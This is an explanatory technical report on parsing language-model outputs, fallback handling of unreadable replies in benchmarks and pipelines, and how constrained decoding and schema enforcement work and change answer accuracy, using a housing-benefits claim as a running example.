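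Some programs replace an unreadable output with the last readable value. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) studies how models influence each other's estimates over many turns, and its program carries the previous estimate forward when retries fail. In one trial, 37.87% of the values were carried forward this way. These values look the same as answers from a model that repeated its estimate. Excluding them from the main summaries did not change the study's conclusions, but they could easily mislead an agency that wanted to know how stable its decisions were.

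An evaluator can avoid choosing a default for unreadable outputs by calculating the result both ways. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests how often a safety judge changes its verdict when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning. It counts each unreadable comparison once as a change and once as no change. After the study set aside 55 items, 153 of 735 comparisons for Gemini Flash were unreadable, so the two rates for those 735 differ by 21 percentage points. A live pipeline cannot return a range instead of making a payment, but its operators can use one to estimate how often the screening model is wrong.

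### Random answers in benchmark scores

Some multiple-choice tests for language models replace an answer that cannot be read with a guess. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a widely used test with up to ten options per question, searches the output for an answer with two patterns and, if both fail, picks an option at random. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, describe such guessing as part of the standard procedure. If a share u of the answers is unreadable and each question has k options, guessing adds u/k to the score on average. The gain is 2 percentage points with ten options and 20% of answers unreadable, and 12.5 points with four options and half of the answers unreadable.

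Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, ran the official scoring code of eight benchmarks on the outputs of five openly available models that read images as well as text. On the science test ScienceQA, the code accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." It failed to read 507 of Llama-3.2-11B's answers, 460 of which contained the form with brackets. The score for the same outputs depends on what happens next:

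| Treatment of unread answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Mark them wrong | 14.5% |
| Pick a random option | 44.8% |
| Accept the brackets and mark the rest wrong | 74.3% |

Guessing gave the model undeserved credit, but the score was still far below its real performance. Guessing also hid the fault, because 44.8% could pass for the result of a mediocre model, while 14.5% is so low that someone would probably have looked at the replies.

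Other benchmarks assign a reply that cannot be read to the option with the most similar spelling. MMAD, a test of industrial inspection, does this however small the similarity. When a model replied "The object is a nail" to a question about whether a part was defective, the scorer recorded "Yes", which was the right answer. This rule raised Pixtral-12B's score to 65.6%, from 44.4% when unreadable replies were marked wrong. It made no difference to three other models, which always replied with a clean letter, so an evaluation on those three would not have revealed the problem.

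### Repair, and when to involve a person

Readers in Hasan and Lwowski's study examined 110 of the unreadable MMAD replies without knowing the right answers, and found a clear choice in only 23% of them. A second model that had to turn every reply into "yes" or "no" would have invented an answer, or picked one of several, for the rest.

Repair works better if the second model can report that a reply contains no single answer to recover. Hasan and Lwowski gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same instructions as the human readers, including labels for "no answer" and "several answers", and it agreed with the human label on 127 of 130 replies. Twenty of those replies were easy controls, but the result is relevant to a live pipeline because the model had no access to the right answers. Repair is safer still when ordinary code can fix the format without changing the decision, for example by removing a sentence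 before a JSON object.

If neither a retry nor a repair yields a decision, the program can avoid inventing one only by holding the claim and sending it to a caseworker, along with the documents and the model's reply. The caseworker can ask the landlord for the missing renewal. Developers have to write this step into the program, because in the systems Weng and colleagues studied, 73% of the outputs that affected what the program did next never reached a person.

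Whether this is practical for an agency depends on how many claims end up in the review queue. Parse failures alone may add few. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) had a model grade answers 486,620 times, and fewer than 0.01% of its verdicts needed the tolerant parser. At that rate, an agency with 100,000 claims would send fewer than ten to reviewers. However, "correct" or "incorrect" is a simple format, and a model that often asks for missing documents will produce far more replies without a decision.

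### What to record

The program should save the raw text of every reply, including those that led to a retry, so that failures stay visible. *CausalOdyssey* reports a failure in which the model's reasoning went into a separate field and the main response came back empty. A log of only the parsed value would contain just the fallback ranking the program used instead.

The log should also number each attempt and give a reason for each failure. *STEMGym* logs the model, the attempt number, whether the attempt succeeded, the reason if it did not, and an excerpt of the reply. Its program clears this log at every reset, so an agency copying the design would have to write the entries to permanent storage. The reason should describe the errors that remain after any clean-up. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, removing the code-block marks made only 48.0% of the affected outputs valid. Most of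 the others had length violations, which a log would have missed if it had labelled all the affected outputs as formatting errors.

The final record should show whether the decision came from the first reply, a retry, a repair or a default. An unreadable verdict needs its own value, such as "unreadable", even if the program then blocks the payment. The agency can then calculate the failure rate for each type of claim and check whether claims from people with several jobs need more attempts than others. The number of attempts can also help a reviewer, since a decision on the third try may follow two requests for a missing document.

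A program can report no format failures and still misread the verdicts. In *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), code read a safety model's verdict by comparing the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at the first token. The model always wrote two line breaks before its verdict, so both labels had almost no probability there. The comparison still produced a result every time, and the measured block rate was zero for a model that blocks almost everything. The corrected program also records the combined probability of the two labels and treats a value well below one as a format failure.

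## How does schema enforcement work, and what does it guarantee?

Schema enforcement uses constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would violate the schema as the model writes. This prevents most malformed replies, whereas retries, repairs and defaults deal with them after the model has written them. Constrained decoding can also change which answer the model gives.

### From schema to blocked tokens

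Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every string the schema accepts. For a simple part such as an enum, the result can be a finite automaton, a set of states that each list the characters that may come next. In the `decision` field of the housing claim, the first state accepts `a` or `d`. Only `p` can follow `a`, and so on up to the closing quotation mark. Objects nested to any depth need a more powerful parser that tracks which brackets are still open.

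Compiling takes time, so Anthropic stores each compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use and stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, because the grammar has to cover replies with and without the field. Fields that accept more than one type are especially slow to compile, and Anthropic allows only 16 of them per request. An income field that accepts a number or `null` counts towards this limit, so a developer cannot offer `null` as an escape value in 20 fields of one request.

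*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a parser that reads the unfinished reply during generation and returns the set of tokens that may come next. A token is in this set if at least one valid reply begins with the text so far plus that token. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, illustrate the test with a sum that must contain only odd numbers and have an even total. If the model has written `1+2`, the decoder blocks a plus sign, because it would complete the even number 2. It allows another 2, because `1+22` can still become `1+221`.

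The software then sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If p is the model's probability for a token t and A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability q is

q(t | text so far) = p(t | text so far) / α if t is in A, and 0 otherwise

where α is the sum of p over all the tokens in A. The software then picks the next token from q instead of p. The table shows four steps for the claim with the payslip for £1,260, using invented probabilities.

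| Text so far | What the schema allows next | α | A blocked token |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{` | 0.55 | `Here` |
| `{"monthly_income": ` | a digit or a minus sign | 0.90 | `"£` |
| … `"reason": "Income is` | almost any text | 1.00 | a raw line break |
| … `"decision": "` | `approve` or `deny` | 0.60 | `needs` |

Suppose at the last step the model gives `approve` a probability of 0.5, `deny` 0.1 and all other tokens 0.4. After rescaling, `approve` has 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and `deny` has 17%. The odds between them are still five to one. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that rescaling gives the distribution closest to the model's own among those that use only allowed tokens, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. So rescaling is the best possible rule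 for a single step by this measure, but it can still distort a reply that takes several steps.

### Tokens that do not fit the grammar

A grammar describes characters and units such as numbers and field names, while a model writes tokens, whose boundaries often don't match those units. For example, one token may contain `",`, which ends a string and separates it from the next field. A decoder that handles each unit separately would block this token and make the model write the quotation mark and the comma one at a time. The text looks the same, but this split is rare in the training data, so the model's later predictions may get worse. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) calls this problem token misalignment and finds that it can significantly reduce accuracy. Its proposed decoder, DOMINO, aligns tokens with the grammar and intervenes as little as possible. It does much of the work in advance,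 so it adds little or no delay.

A token can also cover only part of a unit. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar with the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. The parser advances only after a complete operator, so it doesn't move when the model writes `b` and then `v`. The decoder needs a second component, the lexer, to track which operators are still possible.

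In the benefits pipeline, a model might write "deny" as `de` followed by `ny`. The decoder has to allow `de`, even if the model would most likely have gone on to write "defer", which is not in the enum.

### How blocking changes the answer

Suppose the grammar accepts only two strings, "A x" and "B y". The model has a 0.6 probability of starting with A and a 0.4 probability of starting with B. After A it gives x a probability of 0.1, and after B it gives y a probability of 0.9.

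The decoder blocks neither A nor B, because each can still lead to a valid string. After A it allows only x, and after B only y, so it returns "A x" 60% of the time. But the model's probability for the whole string "A x" is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, compared with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "B y". Without blocking, only 0.06/0.42, or 14%, of the model's valid strings would be "A x". The distortion is worse if the decoder always takes the most probable token, because it then returns "A x" every time.

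The same numbers could arise in the benefits pipeline if the model split words as shown below and the enum contained only "approve" and "deny".

| Word | Tokens | Model's own probability | Blocking token by token | Conditioning on the whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| defer | `de` + `fer` | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| approve | `app` + `rove` | 36% | 40% | 86% |
| deny | `de` + `ny` | 6% | 60% | 14% |
| appeal | `app` + `eal` | 4% | 0% | 0% |

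The model assigns "approve" six times the probability of "deny", yet the pipeline denies the claim 60% of the time. "Deny" also receives the probability of "defer" because both words start with the same token. Adding "defer" to the enum would solve this. Failing that, the developer could choose values that don't share a first token with a likely but forbidden answer.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to the decoder committing to an opening whose most probable continuations are all errors. Özgü and colleagues give a more extreme example. Their grammar accepts 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. A model that gives every five-digit binary string the same probability should produce 00000 one time in 17. With blocking, it produces 00000 half the time, because half of its replies start with 0 and 00000 is the only valid string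 that does.

These examples are constructed, and a good prompt makes such cases less likely, because a model whose prompt lists the permitted words will rarely start a different one. Anthropic automatically adds a description of the expected format to the prompt. Lee and colleagues did not test constrained decoding without format guidance in the prompt, because the output was incoherent. In their tests, asking for a format caused more of the accuracy loss than blocking disallowed tokens did.

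### Grammar-aligned decoding

Grammar-aligned decoding is designed to produce the 14% rather than the 60%. It targets the distribution a program would get by retrying the same prompt until a reply is valid. According to *AdapTrack* (2025), any two valid strings in that distribution keep the probability ratio the model gave them. "Approve" and "deny" would therefore stay at six to one.

A decoder can reach this target by multiplying the probability of each allowed token by the chance that the model, without enforcement, would then finish a valid reply. In the example with two strings, that chance is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, which rescale to 14% and 86%. Software with access to the model's probabilities can calculate these rescaled probabilities exactly for a field with two allowed words by scoring both words. It cannot do this for the whole claims schema,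 because the `reason` field can contain almost any text, which leaves far too many continuations to add up.

Practical methods therefore have to trade speed against accuracy. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that plain retrying is slow because fewer than 1% of attempts are valid in many structured tasks. Its proposed method avoids redrawing rejected samples and is still exact. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) discusses sequential Monte Carlo, which extends several partial replies at once and favours those with higher weights.

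Özgü and colleagues trained a small model, SHIM, to predict the chance of a valid ending from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. They trained it on 1,000 unconstrained replies per grammar. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best versions of SHIM came four to five times closer to the target distribution than plain blocking, and they took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp, an earlier method that samples repeatedly and adjusts the probabilities as it goes, took up to 20 times as long as plain blocking. SHIM was about ten times closer to the target than ASAp, which implies that ASAp did worse on average than plain blocking. The tests covered database queries and formulas for binary arithmetic, so the gains could be quite different for a short enum in a JSON object.

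*GrammarRL* (2026) instead changes the model through training. The model writes replies under the grammar and receives a reward for each complete one, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour.

None of these methods restores an answer that the schema forbids. In the example with "defer", perfect grammar-aligned decoding would approve the claim 86% of the time, although the model's most probable answer was to defer it.

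### Masked mass

Masked mass, 1 − α, is the probability that the model placed on tokens the constraint blocked. In the housing claim, it was 0.45 at the opening bracket and 0.40 at the decision. Reddy and colleagues call α feasible mass and show that blocking moves the distribution at each step away from the model's own by log(1/α). With natural logarithms, this is 0.51 for an α of 0.6 and 4.6 for an α of 0.01. The expected total for a reply is the sum of these amounts over its steps, averaged over the replies the decoder writes.

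A high masked mass can leave the odds between the allowed answers unchanged. If every valid reply starts with `{`, blocking "Here" raises the probability of all valid replies by the same factor. The 60% in the two-string example arises because the masked mass is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. If it were the same after both, blocking would give the same result as conditioning on the whole string.

In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object with the answer. The feasible mass, α, is close to zero for the first few tokens, and the model answers 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it first writes an unconstrained draft, it correctly answers 14. Reddy and colleagues attribute the error to low feasible mass. However, the draft also gives the model room to finish the algebra, so this example doesn't show whether the error came from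 low feasible mass or from the lack of room to work.

A benefits agency would benefit most from measuring masked mass in the `decision` field, where it shows how likely the model was to write something other than the permitted words. The program in *Unread or Unenforced?* already records the complement, the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". The meaning of a high masked mass depends on which token was blocked. If it was "Approve" with a capital letter, the constraint only corrected the capitalization, but if it was "needs", the model may have been about to ask for a document. When a word such as "defer" is split into tokens, the masked mass appears only at the second token, so the developer has to log every token of the field.

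### Where the guarantee stops

OpenAI advertises that developers will not have to validate or retry badly formatted responses. Anthropic uses similar language, but its guide later limits the guarantee to "most cases". Both companies list exceptions that a program has to handle.

| What happens | What the program receives | How the program can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The reply reaches the token limit | Possibly unfinished JSON | OpenAI and Anthropic both report why the reply stopped |
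| The model refuses for safety reasons | Text that may not fit the schema | OpenAI fills a separate `refusal` field, and Anthropic gives `refusal` as the reason for stopping |
| OpenAI's content filter stops the reply | Possibly unfinished JSON | OpenAI reports `content_filter` |
| Anthropic's model changes the capitals in an enum value | Complete JSON with a value not on the list | Only by comparing the value with the list |

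The decoder guarantees only that the text so far can still become valid, so a reply can follow the grammar at every step and still end without its closing bracket. In the claims schema, `decision` comes last, so a truncated reply loses it first. OpenAI warns that in its older JSON mode, the model may write spaces or line breaks until it reaches the token limit if the prompt does not ask for JSON. This can happen because JSON allows any amount of white space between elements.

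A refusal from Anthropic's model comes with the status code for a successful request, so a program that checks only this code will treat the refusal as a normal reply. Anthropic warns that including a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning can trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

The change in capitalization usually affects the first letter of a word after a space. In the benefits pipeline, "approve" is probably safe, but the escape value "insufficient evidence" could come back as "insufficient Evidence". A program that tests for an exact match would then miss the abstention, and Anthropic's interface would report no error. Anthropic recommends ignoring capitalization when comparing values.

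The model may also write fields in a different order from the schema. OpenAI follows the schema's order. Google does too for Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to its *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. Anthropic's models write required fields first. If a developer made `reason` optional and left `decision` required, an Anthropic model would give its decision before its reason.

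No provider supports every feature of JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON. The table below compares the current guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum or maximum for a number | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | No | Yes |
| Optional fields | No, but a field may accept `null` | Up to 24 per request | Yes |
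| Objects with fields that the schema does not list | No | No | Yes |

Suppose the developer adds a minimum of zero to `monthly_income`. Anthropic returns an error if the program sends it this schema directly. Most of Anthropic's software libraries instead remove the minimum, mention it in the field's description and send the simplified schema. Some then check the reply against the original schema. Without that check, the model can ignore the minimum, and the program would accept an income of −1260. Databricks, which hosts models from several companies, says in its documentation that its service does not enforce limits on the length or size of objects and arrays. A developer who relies on such a limit has to check it in ordinary code.

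A schema can also force the model to return an empty object. Suppose a developer wants a `deductions` object that maps each deduction on a payslip to its amount, but does not know the deductions' names in advance. Anthropic's models can write only the fields that the schema lists, and this schema lists none, so they always return `{}`. Anthropic's Java and Ruby libraries raise an error for such a schema, but its Python and TypeScript libraries send it. The developer can instead use a list in which each item has one field for the name and another for the amount. The model can still return an empty list unless the schema requires at least one item, but that requirement would rule out the correct answer for a claimant with no deductions.

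### A prototype that always returned valid JSON

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype whose outputs were all valid JSON but all unusable. The prototype turned the log of an industrial shift into a summary for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. It gave the model the whole log and asked for the whole summary in a single prompt. None of the summaries had content in every required section. Some sections lacked their fields and others held empty lists, so the next crew could not have told an uneventful shift from a missing record.

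Enforcing a strict schema would have prevented the missing fields, which suggests that the prototype did not enforce one. But a strict schema would still have allowed the empty lists unless it set a minimum length, which might have led the model to invent events for a quiet shift.

The developers checked whether each output field's exact value already existed in the log. More than half did, including timestamps, entry numbers and severity levels. In the new design, ordinary code copies these values. The model only assigns each entry to a section and fills in the fields that require interpretation. The code then matches the model's answers to the log by entry number. If the model returns a value for a copied field that differs from the log, the code keeps the log's value and records the discrepancy.

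This raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47% across 15 test logs. In every failure, the operator had recorded no system conditions during the shift, and the code had left the corresponding sections empty. The developers changed the code to write an entry stating what it had checked and that it had found nothing. The share then rose to 73% and finally to 100%, and it stayed there when they switched to a different model.

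The final figure is weak evidence about the model, because ordinary code now fills any section the model leaves empty. All the logs were synthetic, and the developers designed the fixes from failures on those logs. A complete summary can still put an event in the wrong section. The copied fields are the stronger result, because they come straight from the log and the model cannot change them.

A benefits agency could divide its schema in the same way. If an employer sends the income as data, the program can copy £1,260 and compare it with the £1,800 limit without using a model, so the false £2,160 from the earlier example could not occur. The model might then judge only whether the tenancy agreement is current, and the program would combine that judgement with the income to decide. If the only evidence of income is a photograph of a payslip, a model still has to read the amount, and schema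 enforcement cannot guarantee that the reading is correct.

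## Does a required format make the answers less accurate?

The invented probabilities for "approve" and "deny" show that blocking tokens can turn an approval into a denial. It is hard to measure how much accuracy real models lose this way, because a new format usually changes the prompt, the room the model has to work through the problem, and the way the program reads the answer at the same time. Researchers have argued since 2024 about which of these matters most.

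### The 2024 dispute

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned less accurately when answering in a format such as JSON than in free text. Accuracy fell on school maths problems and on a task that involved joining the last letters of several names. The company dottxt, which develops software for constrained decoding, replied that the comparison was unfair because the prompts for the two conditions were not equivalent.

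*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with the original prompts and two of the original models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first and last columns use the same free text, but a larger model, Qwen3-32B, extracted the answers for the last column.

| Task and model | Free text, searched for "answer is:" | JSON under enforcement | Free text, read by a larger model |
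|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Llama-3 8B | 66.2 | 48.9 | 74.7 |
| School maths, Gemma-2 9B | 82.7 | 84.2 | 86.5 |
| Last letters, Llama-3 8B | 41.9 | 28.0 | 70.1 |
| Last letters, Gemma-2 9B | 9.3 | 39.0 | 56.8 |

Llama clearly did worse in JSON. Gemma's result depends on the parser used for its free-text answers. With a parser that searches for "answer is:", JSON seems to quadruple Gemma's score on the letters task, but with a better parser, JSON lowers the score by 17.8 points. A weak free-text parser can therefore hide a real loss of accuracy, and a program that parses free text well but JSON badly can make JSON answers seem less accurate than they are.

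### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee and colleagues designed their April 2026 experiments to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Ten models answered competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles in free text. They then answered the same questions when prompted to use JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX (a typesetting language), both with and without constrained decoding. The formats had a place for reasoning before the answer. A correct answer counted even if the reply broke the format.

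For the six models with public weights, requesting the format alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also tested 72 combinations of model, task and format and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of these, the effect was already present when the format was only requested. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate.

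The average loss from enforcement is small, but it is larger for maths in JSON, the case that matters most to many developers. Averaged across the six models, the published results show a loss of 6.6 points from asking for JSON and another 4.3 from enforcing it. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points when the prompt asked for JSON and 10.9 more when the decoder enforced it.

Requesting a format seems to reduce accuracy mainly by changing how much the model writes. In about 110,000 pairs of replies to the same question, the formatted reply was shorter 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction. Of the answers that were right in free text, 24.1% became wrong when the prompt requested a format, and 25.9% when the decoder also enforced it. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the software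 sampled tokens at random and each question got only one reply per condition. But chance should affect both rates about equally, so their similarity supports the conclusion that enforcement adds little to the harm. Including schema descriptions and worked examples in the prompt did not remove the loss of accuracy.

Part of the accuracy loss that Lee and colleagues first measured came from parsing errors. Their scoring program missed correct maths answers in unfamiliar markup, such as "10%" where the reference answer was "10". Using a language model to compare the answers instead cut the average loss on maths from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

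Three of the four closed models (those available only through their makers' interfaces) lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. The table shows the change in accuracy from free-text answers, in percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of question.

| Model | Format requested | JSON enforced | Other formats enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −3.3 | −9.6 |
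| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | +1.5 | −21.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 | not available |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 | not available |

The gains come mostly from the logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues inspected 100 puzzles for each of two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok, that the model had solved only in a structured format. The models' free-text errors on these puzzles were mostly real reasoning errors, so the template seems to have helped them work through the clues in order.

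GPT-5.4 nano is also the exception. When the decoder enforced XML on the maths problems, its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. Its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and the answer field often contained a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and enforcement. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on enforced JSON and that this training did not carry over to other grammars. An agency that uses JSON would not have this problem, but one that switched to XML to suit an older system might.

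Four models from three companies are too few to show that closed models in general no longer have the problem. None of the four was its maker's flagship, and the schemas were simple.

### The no-harm proof

The group that repeated the 2024 tests has since argued, in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), that blocking invalid tokens cannot lower accuracy in a fair comparison. They prove this for the case where the prompt and reasoning are fixed and the model then writes only its answer.

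Let p be the probability that the model, without enforcement, writes the exact tokens of the correct answer. At each step, the decoder divides the probability of every allowed token by α, the total probability of the allowed tokens. If the schema permits the correct answer, the decoder blocks none of that answer's tokens, so the probability of the whole answer becomes

p / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

Each α is at most 1, so dividing p by the αs cannot make it smaller. p rises if, at any step of the correct answer, the decoder blocks a token that the model might otherwise have written. The result also holds for software that always takes the most probable token, because if each token of the correct answer was the most probable among all tokens, it is still the most probable among the allowed ones.

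The earlier example, in which the model could write "defer", "approve", "deny" or "appeal", fits the proof. Enforcement raised the probability of "approve" from 36% to 40% and of "deny" from 6% to 60%. Whichever of the two is right, the pipeline is more likely to return it, because the model can no longer write "defer" or "appeal".

But a program that retried the same prompt until it got one of the two words would return "approve" 86% of the time. If "approve" is right, enforcement gives 40% accuracy, better than 36% but much worse than 86%. The proof compares enforcement only with a program that accepts the first reply and counts it as wrong if it is invalid, so it does not show that enforcement beats a pipeline with retries or a tolerant parser.

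The proof also doesn't cover reasoning that the model writes under the constraint. If the reasoning goes into a JSON string, the decoder may block some of its tokens, such as a raw line break, and the model may then reason differently. Nguyen and colleagues treat this case separately and conclude that accuracy could rise or fall. They forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually helped but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on a set of competition problems.

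Another assumption is that the correct answer is one particular sequence of tokens, all of them allowed. This assumption fails under token misalignment, in which the decoder permits a text but blocks its usual tokens, and the correct answer can then become less probable than it would be without the restriction. It also fails if the correct response to a claim is to ask for a document but the enum contains only "approve" and "deny".

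### What the measured gains consist of

Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if it doesn't match the expected format exactly. For example, Gemma-2 9B scored 0% on school maths when the prompt asked for JSON, and only 0.2% of its replies parsed. It scored 86.7% when the decoder enforced the format. Across the models, a common cause of such failures was correct JSON inside code-block marks, which a developer can remove with a line of code. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may seem harsh, but point out that if a program accepts the marks, the schema must allow them too, or the decoder will block an answer that would have counted as correct.

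Their other experiments better show what enforcement can add. For the results in the table, each model reasoned in free text, then answered the four-name letters task in JSON. The decoder enforced either the JSON format alone or both the format and an answer of exactly four letters.

| Model | No enforcement | Format enforced | Format and four letters enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
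| Gemma-2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

Enforcing the format alone made almost no difference to most of these models, because they already followed it. The rule about length helped all of them, by up to 17.4 points. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but gave the answer as "oya". With the rule, the decoder prevented the model from closing the string after three letters, and the model wrote "oyaa". Some of the other gains came only from tidying up the answer, such as turning "h e n e" into "hene".

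In a benefits pipeline, similar rules could require a payment amount to be a whole number of pence or a case number to have eight digits. These rules help when the model has worked out the right answer but makes a mistake when copying it.

The experiment closest to an approve-or-deny decision had four small models label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When the prompt still asked for those labels but the decoder allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. This suggests that an enum should use the same words as the prompt. If the prompt asks the model to approve or deny a claim but the schema accepts only "eligible" and "ineligible", accuracy may fall.

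### Why small models can get worse as validity rises

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The main experiment gave each of three models (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) 1,000 problems, including two-step arithmetic, true-or-false logic and keeping track of who holds an object. The models answered in JSON, which was either requested in the prompt or enforced by a schema that contained only the answer.

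| Share of replies | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a usable form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcement cut the share of right answers almost in half, but it hardly changed the share that were both right and usable by a strict program, because most of the lost answers had been in replies that such a program would have rejected. On two-step arithmetic, 32.2% of the answers were right when the prompt only asked for JSON, but just 3.3% were both right and in usable JSON. With enforcement, 5.3% were right. A tolerant parser could have recovered many of the answers that enforcement lost.

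The schema probably explains much of the loss on arithmetic, because an object with only an answer field makes the model give the result without writing down any intermediate steps. Without enforcement, the model can ignore the format and work through the problem first. Ray also suggests that a small model has little capacity to solve a problem and format the answer at the same time. The decoder may also have to mask more probability, since a model that often breaks the format gives more of it to tokens that must be blocked.

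The effect of enforcing a format varied by model. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 20.0 points of accuracy, and the larger Qwen2.5-3B lost 15.3 in a separate test. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate because its accuracy had been so low without enforcement.

Ray's most striking result comes from a calendar task in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a JSON object with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. All 200 objects were valid whether or not the decoder enforced the schema, but enforcing it lowered the share with every detail right from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 objects with an error under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. For example, a 30-minute meeting with Leo was recorded as 180 minutes.

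Blocking invalid tokens cannot easily explain this drop, because if the model already writes valid objects every time, a decoder that blocks only invalid tokens should leave its output almost unchanged. Something else must have differed. The decoder may have required a fixed field order or spacing that the validity check did not, or the software may have handled the two kinds of request differently. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed from one serving program to another and had to patch one of the programs to make it work. The calendar result is therefore a good reason to test the whole system with and without enforcement, but weak evidence about constrained decoding in general.

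*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, September 2026) found the opposite pattern. Chavan gave five models 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt, filling in a schema and choosing a function to call. The content scores below are on a scale from 0 to 1. Those with the format enforced come from XGrammar, one of two constrained-decoding programs in the study.

| Model | Valid without enforcement | Content score without enforcement | Content score with enforcement |
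|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Enforcing the format made every output valid, and no model's content score fell under XGrammar. These tasks mostly involve finding and copying information, so the models did not need much space to reason. Some of the gain also came from how the answers were scored. On the receipt task, two models wrote the price as the text "4.98" instead of the number 4.98, and their content score was zero until enforcement corrected the type. Each model did only 14 tasks, so a single task changes its validity rate by about 7 percentage points.

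Enforcing the format did not ensure that a model completed the task. Qwen3-0.6B had to search the web and then send an email, but it called only the search function, with or without enforcement. This output was valid because the schema required at least one call, not both. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the scoring program checked only that the email had a body.

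The two studies suggest that enforcing a format in the benefits pipeline could help a small model when it copies an income from a payslip. Enforcement could make the model less accurate when it has to add up the wages from three jobs and the schema only has a field for the total.

### Letting the model reason first

The simplest remedy is to put a `reason` field before the `decision` field, as in the housing-claim schema, so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a small test by Ray with four models, this raised accuracy from 26.8% with an answer-only schema to 36.5%. It requires only extra tokens, but the model must still reason within the required format.

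A model can answer in free text first, and a second call can then put that answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues compared this two-pass method with a single pass in their 72 combinations. The second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of them and reduced it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. It also makes the user wait longer and roughly doubles the number of tokens.

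Many newer models can also write a hidden reasoning trace before the visible reply. Turning this on improved accuracy in 43 of the 72 combinations, by 9.2 points on average, but reduced it in 11, mostly on the logic puzzles. Some of the gain comes from the usual benefit of longer reasoning rather than from overcoming the format.

In Nguyen and colleagues' In-Writing method, the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and the decoder then enforces the schema for the rest of the reply. An opening brace is a risky trigger because it may appear during the reasoning and cut it short. The token that would normally end the reply is safer. The decoder intercepts this token and makes the model add a JSON object. In one example, Llama worked out that a dancer's partner was Helga but did not name the matching option, and the added object gave it as A.

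The group's later paper compares three of these methods on school maths. All the scores below were measured with both the format and a whole-number answer enforced.

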